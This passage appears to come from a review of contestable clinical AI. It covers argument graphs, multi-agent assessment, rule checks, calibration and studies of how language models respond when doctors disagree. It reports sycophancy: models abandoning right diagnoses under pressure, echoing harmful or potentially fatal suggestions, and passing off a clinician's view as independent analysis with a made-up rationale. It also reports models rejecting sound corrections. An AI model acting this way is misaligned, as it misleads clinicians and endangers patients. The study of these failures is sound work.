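The booking error needs both kinds of change, because correcting the fact helps only this woman, while changing the definition also protects later patients. General changes are riskier because a mistake in the shared graph could affect hundreds of patients before anyone notices, whereas a doctor's mistake about one patient's asthma endangers only that patient. A hospital would probably want a second person to approve changes to the shared graph.

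### ArgEval and the treatment of brain tumours

Dejl, Williams and Toni designed their system, ArgEval, for general contestation. A language model reads clinical guidelines, lists the possible treatments and writes a general graph for each, with a condition attached to every argument. For example, one argument against surgery applies only if the tumour involves an "eloquent" part of the brain (one that controls functions such as speech or movement) or if the patient scores below 50 on the Karnofsky scale, which measures how well someone copes with daily life.

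When a patient arrives, the model extracts the relevant facts from the notes. The software removes every argument whose condition is not met, along with any arguments beneath it. It then applies DF-QuAD to the rest.

The researchers tested ArgEval on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The model extracted 179 treatment entries from four guidelines, and the researchers cut these to the nine most common single treatments. They generated 360 short patient descriptions, one for each combination of four ages, three results of a tumour gene test, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations and two sexes. They labelled each of the 3,240 pairs of patient and treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, using rules that an oncologist informed and reviewed. The main measure was the share of ArgEval's scores that fell in the range for the correct label.

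| Method | With gpt-oss-20b | With Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| Graphs written afresh for each patient (four versions) | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% |
| ArgEval (eight versions) | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% |

The best version of ArgEval was slightly more accurate than the language model alone, and the worst was far less accurate. The versions differed only in settings such as the depth of the graph and whether the language model also chose the claim's base score. Dejl and colleagues attribute the spread in accuracy to the shared graphs, since a flaw in one affects every patient. The accuracy measure is lenient because the score ranges overlap, so a score of 0.49, for example, counts as correct for both "maybe recommended" and "not recommended".

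For the contestation test, the researchers chose a version of middling accuracy and one patient for whom it had ranked two unsuitable treatments, surgery and a 60 Gy course of radiotherapy, above a suitable drug. The graph for the 60 Gy course had four supporting arguments and two attacking ones. The attacking arguments were correct that older patients usually do better with 40 Gy, but the supporting arguments outweighed them. The researchers slightly raised the base scores of the attacking arguments and lowered those of the supporting ones. The surgery graph already contained the right objections, but the model had failed to infer that they applied to this patient, whose tumour was in the thalamus, deep in the brain. For this graph, the researchers rewrote the descriptions of what the model should look for in the notes.

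These changes corrected the advice for that patient and raised the match rate across all 360 patients from 80.1% to 87.8%, a net gain of about 250 labels. This is strong evidence that a general correction can also improve advice for other patients, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew the right answers and how the system worked. A third of the patients had a tumour in the thalamus, and all 360 came from the same few variables, so a correction for one was likely to fit many others. Real patients vary much more. Even after the corrections, ArgEval matched only about three more labels than the same language model on its own. No doctor took part, so the study doesn't show whether clinicians could find these faults or would change the right numbers.

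### Graphs that contain only attacks

Some systems don't assign strengths to arguments. In *ArgMed-Agents* (Hong, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), one language model proposed treatments and another checked each proposal against standard critical questions, such as whether it has side effects and whether there are alternatives. When a proposal failed a question, the first model wrote a new argument attacking that proposal. A program then searched the graph of arguments for acceptable ones. An argument is acceptable if nothing attacks it, or if another argument attacks its attacker.

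One example concerns an 18-year-old woman with migraines and essential tremor, a disorder that makes the hands shake. The system considered valproic acid, propranolol and verapamil. One argument attacked valproic acid because it can damage the liver and harm a fetus, and another because it could worsen her tremor. The three proposals also attacked one another because the system treats them as alternatives. No argument about side effects attacked propranolol or verapamil, so the system offered either. A doctor would probably prefer propranolol because it also treats tremor, but the formal graph records only attacks, not reasons in favour of a drug.

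ArgMed-Agents, using GPT-4, answered 83.3% of 300 medical exam questions correctly, compared with 71.4% when GPT-4 reasoned step by step and 67.8% when it answered directly. On 300 questions about research abstracts, the figures were 81.6%, 77.2% and 72.9%. Having GPT-4 argue against its own proposals therefore seems to have improved its accuracy, although newer models may gain less.

The evidence on explanations is weaker. Hong and colleagues write that the explanations increase users' confidence, but they tested the explanations by having a language model predict the system's decision from a record of its reasoning. The model predicted correctly in 91% of cases, compared with 73% for step-by-step reasoning. This shows that the decision follows from the record, but not that a doctor could use the record to find a mistake.

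Hong and colleagues also conjecture that the language model has made a reasoning error if, and only if, no decision in the graph is acceptable. They found identifiable errors in 63% of the cases without an acceptable decision, so the lack of one is a reasonable warning sign, but it was a false alarm in up to 37% of those cases. It is more worrying for a doctor when the graph yields an acceptable decision that is wrong, and they don't report how often that happens.

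### Which change would reverse the conclusion

*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) studies graphs in which each argument has a base score and each link between arguments has a weight from 0 to 1. The base score expresses how far someone believes an argument. The weight expresses how relevant that argument is to the one it supports or attacks, and determines how much of its strength carries over. Given a target strength for the claim, the algorithm calculates how sensitive the claim is to each weight, adjusts the weights accordingly, and repeats until the claim reaches the target. A doctor with little time could use these sensitivities to choose which argument to check.

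In the running case, after the doctor adds the asthma argument, the claim is at 0.405. Small changes to the weight on the knee replacement affect it most. The asthma argument has about four fifths as much influence, and the kidney argument less than a sixth. With everything else unchanged, reducing the weight on the asthma argument from 1 to about 0.61 returns the claim to 0.5. The doctor can therefore stop thinking about the kidneys and ask the patient about the operation, or see whether her breathing eases after the inhaler.

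The algorithm works just as well when the target is wrong, so a doctor determined to avoid the scan could use it to find the easiest number to alter. Yin and colleagues tested it only on synthetic graphs that imitate recommender systems and neural networks, and counted reaching the target as success. The later paper *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to explain why one claim ends up stronger than another, and includes a healthcare demonstration. Comparing two claims is closer to the choice a doctor usually faces, here between the scan and the blood test.

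### Keeping separate opinions visible

Another way to give a doctor something to dispute is to have several AI agents assess the patient separately and display their disagreements. *CHORAL* (Koh, Kang et al., 2026) presents such a system for psychiatric follow-up. It uses patients' own symptom reports and records of their sleep, movement and phone use to predict how they will be in two weeks.

One agent summarises how the patient has changed. Four others then assess depression, anxiety, stress and sleep, each without seeing the others' conclusions. They can request more evidence from the record, and anything missing from it becomes a question for the patient. A coordinating agent combines the four assessments, and the four agents check whether it has represented their assessments fairly, which can lead to up to three rounds of revision. The clinician sees a summary first and can open the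 original assessments, the objections and the revisions.

Koh and colleagues tested the predictions on 74 college students. CHORAL's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy for students who later had high symptoms and for those who later had low ones, was 0.673. A single agent that did the whole task in one pass scored 0.639, and assuming that nothing would change scored 0.672. That assumption misses every deterioration, whereas CHORAL detected 118 of 295. But only 29% of CHORAL's warnings about students who were well at the time proved correct, so clinicians would have good reason to challenge them.

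Without the coordinating agent, the system caught 137 of the deteriorations but raised more false alarms. Combining the assessments therefore seems to remove some correct warnings along with the false ones. A clinician can recover the correct ones only if the separate assessments remain visible.

In a second study, 22 psychiatry clinicians each reviewed four cases, two with CHORAL and two with the single agent, and rated both systems on seven-point scales.

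| What clinicians rated | Single agent | CHORAL | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing alternative interpretations | 4.25 | 5.41 | Yes |
| Finding grounds for challenge | 4.45 | 5.07 | Yes |
| Telling what to rely on from what to verify | 4.61 | 5.11 | Yes |
| Deciding which concerns to prioritise | 4.95 | 5.02 | No |
| Amount and organisation of information | 4.70 | 4.50 | No |

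In interviews, clinicians said that with the single agent they could disagree with the conclusion but had to work out which step they disagreed with. With CHORAL they could point to a particular interpretation and call it too strong for the evidence. That is more convenient, but the study relied on clinicians' ratings and didn't measure whether they challenged wrong predictions more often than right ones, or whether their own predictions improved. The single-agent version also lacked the screens that showed the agents' deliberation, so clinicians may have been rating the display rather than the use of several agents.

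One clinician admitted that they probably wouldn't read every exchange but felt more comfortable knowing the answer had been checked from several angles. Koh and colleagues warn against this comfort, because all the agents run on the same language model and may make the same mistakes. The clinicians also worked from reports prepared in advance, so they could find something to object to but, unlike a doctor using an argument graph, could not change the prediction by objecting.

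### Checking a neural network against clinical rules

Argument graphs need evidence in words, but much of medicine depends on images and signals, which neural networks handle better. Some developers therefore use a network to interpret the data and add written rules that check or complete its output. *From Signals to Causes* (2026) proposes such a design for estimating clinical risk. The system shows which rule it applied, and when a guideline changes an age limit, staff can edit the rule without retraining the network. *Beyond Black-Box AI* (2025) recommends a similar combination for dementia care, with rules that clinicians update by hand.

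If the breathless woman's hospital had a rule against giving contrast dye to patients with poor kidney function unless a senior doctor agrees, the system could display that rule beside the network's advice to scan her. The doctor would still have to decide which to follow, because the network may have failed to account for her kidney function, or the danger of a clot may justify an exception. The rule layer also wouldn't reveal that her operation was postponed, because it uses the same faulty record.

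Before software can compare a recommendation with a guideline, it must establish that the guideline applies to the patient. VerClin, the system in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026), turns a guideline's conditions into a form that a computer can run and a person can inspect, then matches them to the patient's evidence. The paper reports how VerClin screens guidelines, but not whether its clinical conclusions are correct. *How Compliant is Sepsis Treatment?* (2026) uses a language model to standardise messy records and applies expert-validated rules to give the treatment patients received a graded score instead of a pass or fail. The same method could score a recommendation before a doctor acts on it.

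Researchers can also check the network itself before a hospital uses it. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model examined the internal weights of networks that handle radiotherapy requests under a written protocol. It identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. It also wrongly reported four violations, all of the same rule, in networks that followed it. The researchers didn't test the model's explanations directly by switching off the units it identified as responsible. An audit like this could help a hospital contest a system as a whole, but it is of little use to a doctor with a patient waiting.

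The rules can be wrong too. A patient with several diseases falls under several guidelines, and one may recommend what another forbids. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) translates guideline text into formal logic and searches for such conflicts. It scored 0.861 out of 1 on F1, a measure that falls with both missed conflicts and false reports, and did better than three language models working without the logic. But about 20% of the rules it extracted contained errors, so a doctor who sees a reported conflict should check the original text. *Delta1 with LLM* (2026) describes a method that shows experts which rules cannot all be true together. As the paper acknowledges, this exposes hidden assumptions but can't make a false medical claim true.

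### Are the strengths arbitrary?

To a large extent they are. DF-QuAD is one of several rules, and researchers were still proposing new ones in 2026. Another established rule, quadratic energy, adds up the strengths on each side, takes the difference d, and moves the claim's strength by a fraction d²/(1 + d²) of the distance to 0 or 1. Suppose the doctor had rated his asthma argument at 0.4 instead of 0.7. With DF-QuAD, the claim would end up at 0.51 and the system would recommend the scan. With quadratic energy, the claim would end up at 0.495 and the system would not recommend it. The patient is the same in both cases, and no medical evidence shows which rule is right.

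DF-QuAD also treats arguments as independent. If the doctor enters asthma as a single attacking argument with a score of 0.5, the claim's final score is 0.475. If he enters the wheeze and the asthma separately at 0.5 each, the final score is about 0.39, although both describe the same illness. A language model that makes the same point in three wordings would inflate its side in the same way.

The formula also doesn't test whether an objection is sound. A language model in free conversation may agree with a doctor who is wrong, though better training might reduce that fault. An argument graph is designed to accept whatever the doctor enters. If he gives a false statement a strength of 1, the software still calculates its consequences. So a graph can't by itself meet the requirement that the response depend on the merits of the objection. But it can record which statement he added and how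 strong he thought it was, which a colleague can check much more easily than a click on "dismiss".

Some of the arbitrariness is harmless. With DF-QuAD, any strength above about 0.43 for the asthma argument reverses the original advice, so a doctor who hesitates between 0.6 and 0.8 doesn't need to choose between them. A system could display this range and warn the doctor when the conclusion depends on a small difference in strength or on the choice of rule.

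### Does the graph show the real reasons?

Dejl and colleagues call their graphs faithful explanations, which is true of the final step, because the software calculates the recommendation from the graph alone. But a language model chose the arguments and their strengths, and the graph doesn't show why the model gave one argument 0.6 and another 0.3, or what it left out. If the model already tends to recommend a treatment, it may generate strong arguments for that treatment and weak ones against it, and the formula will then recommend it too.

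ArgEval reduces this risk by having the model write the arguments before it sees the patient, so it can't tailor them to a conclusion about that person. The model still extracts the facts, and this step failed for surgery in the contestation test. If the model also chooses the claim's base score, part of the verdict depends on a number given without reasons. The versions of ArgEval that allowed this matched 44% to 77% of the labels, compared with 69% to 88% for the versions that started every claim at 0.5. Vasileiou and colleagues propose linking every argument to the passage it came from. These links would help with facts and guideline claims, but they couldn't justify an argument's strength.

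### The time it takes

Editing also takes time that a doctor may not have. ArgEval produces a separate graph for each treatment, so checking all nine for a glioblastoma patient could mean reading dozens of arguments. A team planning weeks of cancer treatment may have time for this, but a doctor with a breathless patient has only minutes. Vasileiou and colleagues list as an open question whether inspecting and correcting arguments takes longer than working without the system.

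The clinicians who used CHORAL thought it more useful before an appointment than during one. Several didn't want to read the whole deliberation, and one asked to see only where the agents disagreed, what changed and what remained unresolved. A designer could similarly shorten an argument graph by first showing only the few arguments whose removal would reverse the advice, and letting doctors open the rest if they have time.

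## How models respond when a doctor disagrees

Typing an objection to a language model takes seconds, far less time than editing an argument graph. But the graph recalculates its conclusion by a fixed formula, whereas a doctor can't predict how a language model will respond. Many models tend to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy.

A doctor's challenge is useful only if the model changes its answer when the doctor is right and keeps it when the doctor is wrong. Corrigibility is the share of a model's wrong diagnoses that it corrects when a doctor argues for the right one. Resilience is the share of its right diagnoses that it keeps when a doctor argues for a wrong one.

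A model can score 100% on either corrigibility or resilience without being useful. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about 100 patients, and each is right for 50 of them. A model that accepts every objection scores 100% on corrigibility and 0% on resilience, and one that rejects every objection scores the reverse. Both end up with the right answer for 50 patients. A model that scored 80% on both measures would end up with the right answer for 80.

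### What a model does with a doctor's notes

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied how models respond both during a disagreement and earlier, when the doctor has shared his thoughts but nobody has disagreed yet. They took 61 *New England Journal of Medicine* case records of real patients with difficult diagnoses and cut each one off before the clinicians began to discuss it. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, each combining a model with a reasoning setting that controls how much intermediate text it generates before it answers.

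Each configuration listed possible diagnoses and next steps for every case, 20 times under each of three conditions. In the first, it received only the case. In the second, it also received expert notes, which listed the right diagnosis among several others, along with the tests that led to it. In the third, it received the case with misleading notes, which left out the right diagnosis and proposed steps an inexperienced clinician might take. In both conditions with notes, the prompt told the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

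Expert notes raised the share of lists that included the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and every configuration improved. Misleading notes lowered that share by an average of 5.4 points, with a statistically significant drop in 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o had the largest drop, from 56.6% to 26.8%, while Gemini 3 Pro barely declined.

The gain from expert notes is less impressive than it looks, because the notes already contained the right diagnosis. A program that copied it would have scored 100%, and a doctor learns little from seeing their own diagnosis repeated. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of better reasoning from that of repeating the notes.

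Researchers call it content steering when a clinician's own suggestions enter output that the model presents as independent analysis. Because doctors and models often agree anyway, they compared the overlap with its level when the model worked alone. When the model received expert notes, the share of its lists that had at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. GPT-4o shifted in the same way when it received notes that real clinicians had written in an earlier trial, Tool to Teammate.

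Content steering is harder to notice than open agreement. Suppose the doctor treating the breathless woman types that he suspects asthma and plans to send her home after an inhaler, then asks for an independent opinion. The model returns a list of diagnoses with asthma at the top and no mention of a clot. He counts this as a second opinion in his favour, though it may only be his own opinion reworded. He might have been more suspicious if the model had simply replied that he was right.

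Steering may also be worse with real patients, who are always new to the model, than with published cases, because a model that saw a case in training is more likely to keep the right answer. Lopez and colleagues write that no model did significantly better on cases published before its training data ended, but their supplementary table contradicts this for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On older cases, it included the right diagnosis about as often with misleading notes (75.8%) as without them (74.8%). On newer cases, the notes lowered that rate from 66.0% to 58.5%. Each group had only about 30 cases, so the newer ones may have been harder, and other models showed no such pattern.

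### Harmful next steps

The misleading notes also tested whether models repeat dangerous advice. In one case, the right diagnosis was pernicious anaemia, which results from a lack of vitamin B12, but the notes suggested high-dose steroids, antibiotics, a full-body CT scan and sending the patient home with iron tablets. Clinicians rated 246 such steps on a World Health Organization scale that runs from mild harm to death.

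| Worst likely harm | Steps that appeared in at least one of 20 runs | Steps that appeared in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

These are averages across the 21 configurations, whose results differed widely. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 11.1%. Judging from the percentages, there were only 27 such steps, so each one changes a model's score by almost four percentage points.

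The table's figures include steps a model would have proposed without the notes. Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning listed 39.0% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, but its average overlap with the harmful suggestions rose by no more than about half a percentage point after it received the notes. It would probably have proposed most of those steps anyway. GPT-4o's overlap rose by 34.2 points, so the notes were the main reason it listed harmful steps.

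### When the model and the doctor disagree

For the disagreement experiment, Lopez and colleagues used conversations in which the model's list included the right diagnosis. They asked the model to choose one diagnosis and justify it. A simulated clinician then disagreed and gave five reasons for a different diagnosis. This was the right diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, and otherwise a wrong one that the journal's experts had found hard to dismiss.

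The last column of the table assumes, as in the example above, that the doctor is right in half of the disagreements and the model in the other half.

| Model | Corrigibility | Resilience | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 3.0% | 52% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 0.4% | 50% |
| Qwen3-80B Instruct | 93.5% | 25.4% | 59% |
| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 11.9% | 93.4% | 53% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 54.3% | 70% |
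| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3% | 93.8% | 60% |

GPT-4o accepted every correct challenge and 97% of the wrong ones, so it was hardly more useful than a model that always agrees. Qwen3-80B Thinking was nearly as unhelpful because it rejected most challenges, including 88% of the correct ones.

When a doctor disagreed, GPT-5 gave up far fewer right answers with reasoning than without it, but it also corrected far fewer wrong ones. On these figures, the version without reasoning ends up right more often if the doctor is right in more than about 40% of disagreements, and the version with reasoning does better below that. Turning reasoning on would therefore improve results for a junior doctor whose objections are usually wrong, but worsen them for a specialist who objects rarely and with good reason.

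The versions also differ in how much a doctor can learn from their replies. Suppose again that he has an even chance of being right. If GPT-4o gives in, that chance barely changes. It rises to 65% if GPT-5 without reasoning gives in, and to 81% if GPT-5 with reasoning does, because the version with reasoning so rarely gives in to a bad argument. But when the version with reasoning stands firm, his chance falls only to 44%, compared with 20% for the version without it. A concession from the version with reasoning is therefore good evidence that the doctor is right, while a refusal is only weak evidence that he is wrong.

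Lopez and colleagues describe this as the effect of scaling up reasoning, but their figures suggest a sudden jump. GPT-5's corrigibility varied only between 26.3% and 27.5% across its reasoning settings, so reasoning beyond the lowest setting made almost no difference. Their supplement shows that the version without reasoning was a separate chat model, so differences in how OpenAI trained the two models could account for much of the gap.

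The experiment covers only part of what happens at a bedside. The model had already listed the right diagnosis, so the clinician only had to get the model to rank it higher. Getting a model to add a diagnosis it had not listed may be harder. The two measures also come from different cases, and the cases a model gets wrong are probably harder. The clinician had no facts that the model lacked, so they could disagree only about interpretation. The doctor in the running case has heard a wheeze and learned that the operation never took place, and a good model should respond more readily to those facts than to a new interpretation of the old ones.

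This makes it hard to judge whether a model that changes its answer is being sycophantic. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) describes separating sycophantic changes from rational responses to new information as a central difficulty in this research. A doctor's disagreement is some evidence that the model is wrong, even without new facts. A careful colleague might also have doubts after hearing five good reasons for a plausible diagnosis, but giving in 97% of the time is harder to defend.

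### Plausibility, reasons and rank

In 20 of the 21 configurations, the model accepted the plausible wrong diagnosis more often than weaker ones, which either conflicted with the test results or were mistakes only an inexperienced clinician would make. Even GPT-4o accepted the weakest kind less often, though it still did so 78.5% of the time.

The clinician's reasons had opposite effects on different models. When the clinician named the plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-5 without reasoning gave in 16.5% of the time if no reasons were given and 45.7% of the time if they were. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in 73.9% of the time without reasons and 42.9% with them. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement but engage more critically with explicit reasons, although their experiment can't confirm this. If they are right, a doctor who just writes "I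 think it's asthma" would face less scrutiny from Claude Sonnet 4.5 than one who explains why. Lopez and colleagues always gave reasons when arguing for the right diagnosis, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-5 would also ignore a correct diagnosis given without reasons.

A doctor's seniority may also affect whether a model changes its answer. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) describes an exchange in which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer after someone presented as a senior attending physician disagreed. The model then gave a detailed medical rationale for the new answer. A doctor who read only that rationale could easily have believed that the model had chosen the answer on medical grounds. In another exchange, the model kept its answer at first but switched after repeated challenges that contained no new evidence. Letting a model reason at length may not prevent such changes.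 *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that models with a thinking mode often rationalised wrong suggestions in their written reasoning when the pressure came from an authority.

### Asking "Are you sure?"

A doctor who feels uneasy about an answer but can't say why may ask the model whether it is sure. This question lowered accuracy in the test of ten language models mentioned earlier (Samsel, Dharma and colleagues, 2026, *Too agreeable to be accurate?*). Di Palma and colleagues report that more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

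That result could occur even if the models changed wrong answers more readily than right ones. For example, a model that is right in 80 of 100 cases might, after the question, change 10% of its right answers and correct 30% of its wrong ones. It would lose eight cases and gain six, so its accuracy would fall from 80% to 78%. The more accurate a model is to begin with, the more its changes must favor wrong answers for the question to improve its accuracy.

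Some changes in a model's answers may also be unrelated to the question, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* uses a score that adjusts for this random instability. Without such an adjustment, researchers can mistake instability for sycophancy.

In both cases, "Are you sure?" gives no reason to doubt the first answer, so the doctor can't learn from a changed answer what was wrong with it. Di Palma and colleagues distinguish between a model reconsidering its own answer and checking that answer against outside evidence. In the running example, the doctor could check by asking the patient about her knee, which would take no longer than asking the model whether it is sure.

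### Tests of other models

Lopez and colleagues ran their tests in December 2025 and January 2026, and developers have released newer models since. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) put ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through medical conversations in which the user pushed back harder at each turn. Google's Gemini models resisted most, which fits Lopez and colleagues' finding that misleading notes reduced those models' performance only slightly. But Kim and colleagues' Resistance score measures how far a model departs from the user's position, so a high score doesn't show that the model would accept a sound correction.

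*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) examines sycophancy towards patients. Nine models diagnosed cases adapted from two sets of medical questions, MedQA and DiagnosisArena, while another language model played a patient with beliefs of different grades. In one illustrative example, Gemma-3-27B dropped a correct diagnosis within a single turn in favour of "Vorliera syndrome", a disease the researchers had made up.

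A model may treat a doctor's argument differently from a patient's theory, so this example can't show how Gemma-3-27B would respond to a physician. The models that Lopez and colleagues tested differed widely, so a hospital should test the exact version it plans to use on both correct and incorrect arguments from its own doctors.

### Asking for the model's view first

The simplest protection against content steering is to get the model's list before telling it anything about the doctor's thinking. Lopez and colleagues recommend this for models that conform readily. For models that rarely change their minds, they recommend treating the output as a separate second opinion and not arguing with it. They tested neither approach with doctors.

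Having the model answer before the doctor gives an opinion protects only its first answer from his influence. GPT-4o had already chosen the right diagnosis and justified it when it gave in to 97% of wrong arguments. An interface therefore needs to keep the original list on screen beside any revised one, so that the doctor can see what changed after he spoke. Asking the same model again later in the conversation may not bring the first answer back. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found that sycophantic behaviour persisted in 78.5% of cases in tests of ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A doctor who wants an answer uninfluenced by his opinion should probably start a new conversation.

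### Telling the model that the doctor is unsure

Lopez and colleagues also tried adding a statement to the clinician's notes that began "I am not confident in my diagnostic reasoning for this case". Another change was to the standing instructions, which described the user as an inexperienced clinician prone to mistakes. They tested each change alone and both together on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

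With misleading notes and no such warning, GPT-5 had included the right diagnosis 65.1% of the time, down from 75.5%. All three approaches closed the gap for both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. With the statement of doubt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the right diagnosis 73.0% of the time, up from 67.3% and above the 70.5% it achieved on its own. None of the approaches reduced the benefit of expert notes. Even with the statement of doubt, misleading notes made Claude less likely to rank the right diagnosis first, and the other two models gained little or nothing on that measure.

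The warnings were much less effective against the most dangerous suggestions. On average, they cut the share of mildly harmful steps that appeared in at least one run from 53.1% to 20.7%, but the share of potentially fatal steps fell only from 29.6% to 23.5%. For GPT-5, one of the approaches raised the share of potentially fatal steps from 40.7% to 51.9%.

The statement of doubt also asked the model for its own unbiased analysis, so the test can't show which part of the wording helped. The supplement's example of misleading notes with the statement attached includes the right diagnosis and the helpful tests. This is probably a copying error, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the right diagnosis about 90% of the time when the notes contained it, well above the 73.0% reported for this test.

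Lopez and colleagues propose software that prompts doctors to flag their doubts and passes those doubts on to the model. But the doctors who most need protection are confident and wrong, so they have no doubts to flag. Software could add the statement to every message, as the researchers did, but that would misreport what some doctors think. The published results also cover only the model's first list. A model told that the doctor is error-prone may be less likely to accept the doctor's correction later, which could harm patients more than the original steering.

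### Keeping only what recurs

Another safeguard runs the same case through the model 20 times and keeps only the recommendations that appear in more than half of the runs. If the runs are independent, a recommendation that the model makes 30% of the time has about a 2% chance of passing this filter, and one that it makes 70% of the time has about a 95% chance. The filter therefore removes most occasional mistakes, but a mistake that the model makes often is more likely to appear than it would be in a single run.

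Lopez and colleagues report that the filter cut repetition of potentially fatal steps by 83.5%, from 32.1% to 5.3%, and removed them entirely for ten of the 21 configurations. But the 32.1% includes every step that appeared at least once in 20 runs, and a doctor normally asks once. The two columns in the table of harmful steps imply that a single run has between about a 4% and a 19% chance of repeating a given fatal step. Compared with asking once, the filter might therefore reduce the danger by anywhere from nothing to 70%. It also helped least with the models that repeated fatal steps most often. GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of them with the filter because it repeated them so consistently across runs.

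The filter also removes good advice. Of 214 helpful steps in the expert notes, it kept an average of 73.1% and removed 20.5%, and the models never proposed the rest. For the Gemini models, which echoed least, it kept only 51% to 55%. In the running case, a blood test for a clot might appear in eight of 20 lists after the doctor writes that he suspects asthma, and the filter would delete it even though it is the suggestion he most needs to see.

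A system could instead show the doctor that the runs disagree. In *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, a preprint on seven open-weight models, Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) conclude that disagreement between answers can reveal unreliable responses, but that deliberate prompting doesn't prevent them. If he saw eight lists in favour of the blood test and twelve against, he would at least know that the model's answer was unsettled.

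### Changing the training

Lopez and colleagues expect changes in training to help more than any of these safeguards. They attribute much of models' tendency to agree to training methods that developers optimised for consumer chatbots. *When helpfulness backfires* (2025) found that models complied with illogical medical requests even when they had the information to recognise the error, which supports the view that lack of knowledge isn't the main problem. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* reports that further training improved the models' responses to such requests.

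A developer can train a model to refuse plainly illogical requests by rewarding every refusal. Training it to judge a doctor's objections is harder because some of them are right, and rewarding only resistance could produce another model like Qwen3-80B Thinking. The training cases would need to include both sound and unsound objections, with the same confident wording and claims of seniority, so that the model could earn the reward only by weighing the medical argument.

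## Calculating uncertainty and stating its source

The breathless woman either has a clot or doesn't, so her doctor can't check the system's 30% by examining her. Its accuracy still affects what he should do. If 30 in 100 patients with that estimate have an embolism, he needs a strong reason to skip the scan. If only 10 in 100 do, the true risk is below the hospital's 15% threshold and the blood test should come first. Finding out which is true requires the records of many earlier patients.

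### What calibration measures

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of a weather service that forecasts a 70% to 80% chance of rain on 50 days. Rain on 38 of those days would be about right, but rain on only 20 would mean the forecasts were too high.

Suppose the hospital looks up 1,000 earlier patients, groups them by the risk the system gave them, and counts the clots.

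| Predicted risk | Patients | Had an embolism | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 48 | 8% | 2 points |
| 30% | 300 | 60 | 20% | 10 points |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 40% | 20 points |

A reliability diagram plots the observed rate against the predicted rate. The points for a calibrated system lie on the diagonal, and here they fall below it because the system overestimates the risk. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps between the two rates, weighting each by its share of patients: 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.2 percentage points, or 0.062. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting an embolism as 1 and no embolism as 0. It is 0.123 here, and a perfect score is 0.

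The ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, or that the gap is 20 points for the patients at highest risk. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) therefore also reports the largest gap in any group, and average confidence minus average accuracy, which is positive when a model is overconfident.

A system can also be perfectly calibrated without showing the doctor which patients are at higher risk. Of the 1,000 patients, 14.8% had an embolism. A program that gave everyone a risk of 14.8% would have an ECE of zero, but it would never recommend a scan because 14.8% is below the threshold. Its Brier score would be 0.126, slightly worse than the 0.116 the system would get if it kept its three groups and gave them the right risks of 8%, 20% and 40%.

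The constant program lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher risks to patients who have the condition than to those who don't. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than one without it. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that dividing every probability from ADNEX, an ovarian cancer model, by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91. But no woman would score high enough to be recommended advanced surgery, even if her tumour was very likely to be malignant.

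*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two models of heart disease risk in two million British patients. Their AUROCs, which measure how well a model ranks patients by risk, were almost identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated the risk, so at the usual treatment threshold of 20% it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

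Poor calibration also changes a threshold without anyone deciding to. By scanning at 15%, the hospital accepts up to 17 clear scans for every three clots found. If a stated 15% is really 10%, the hospital accepts up to 27 clear scans for every three clots.

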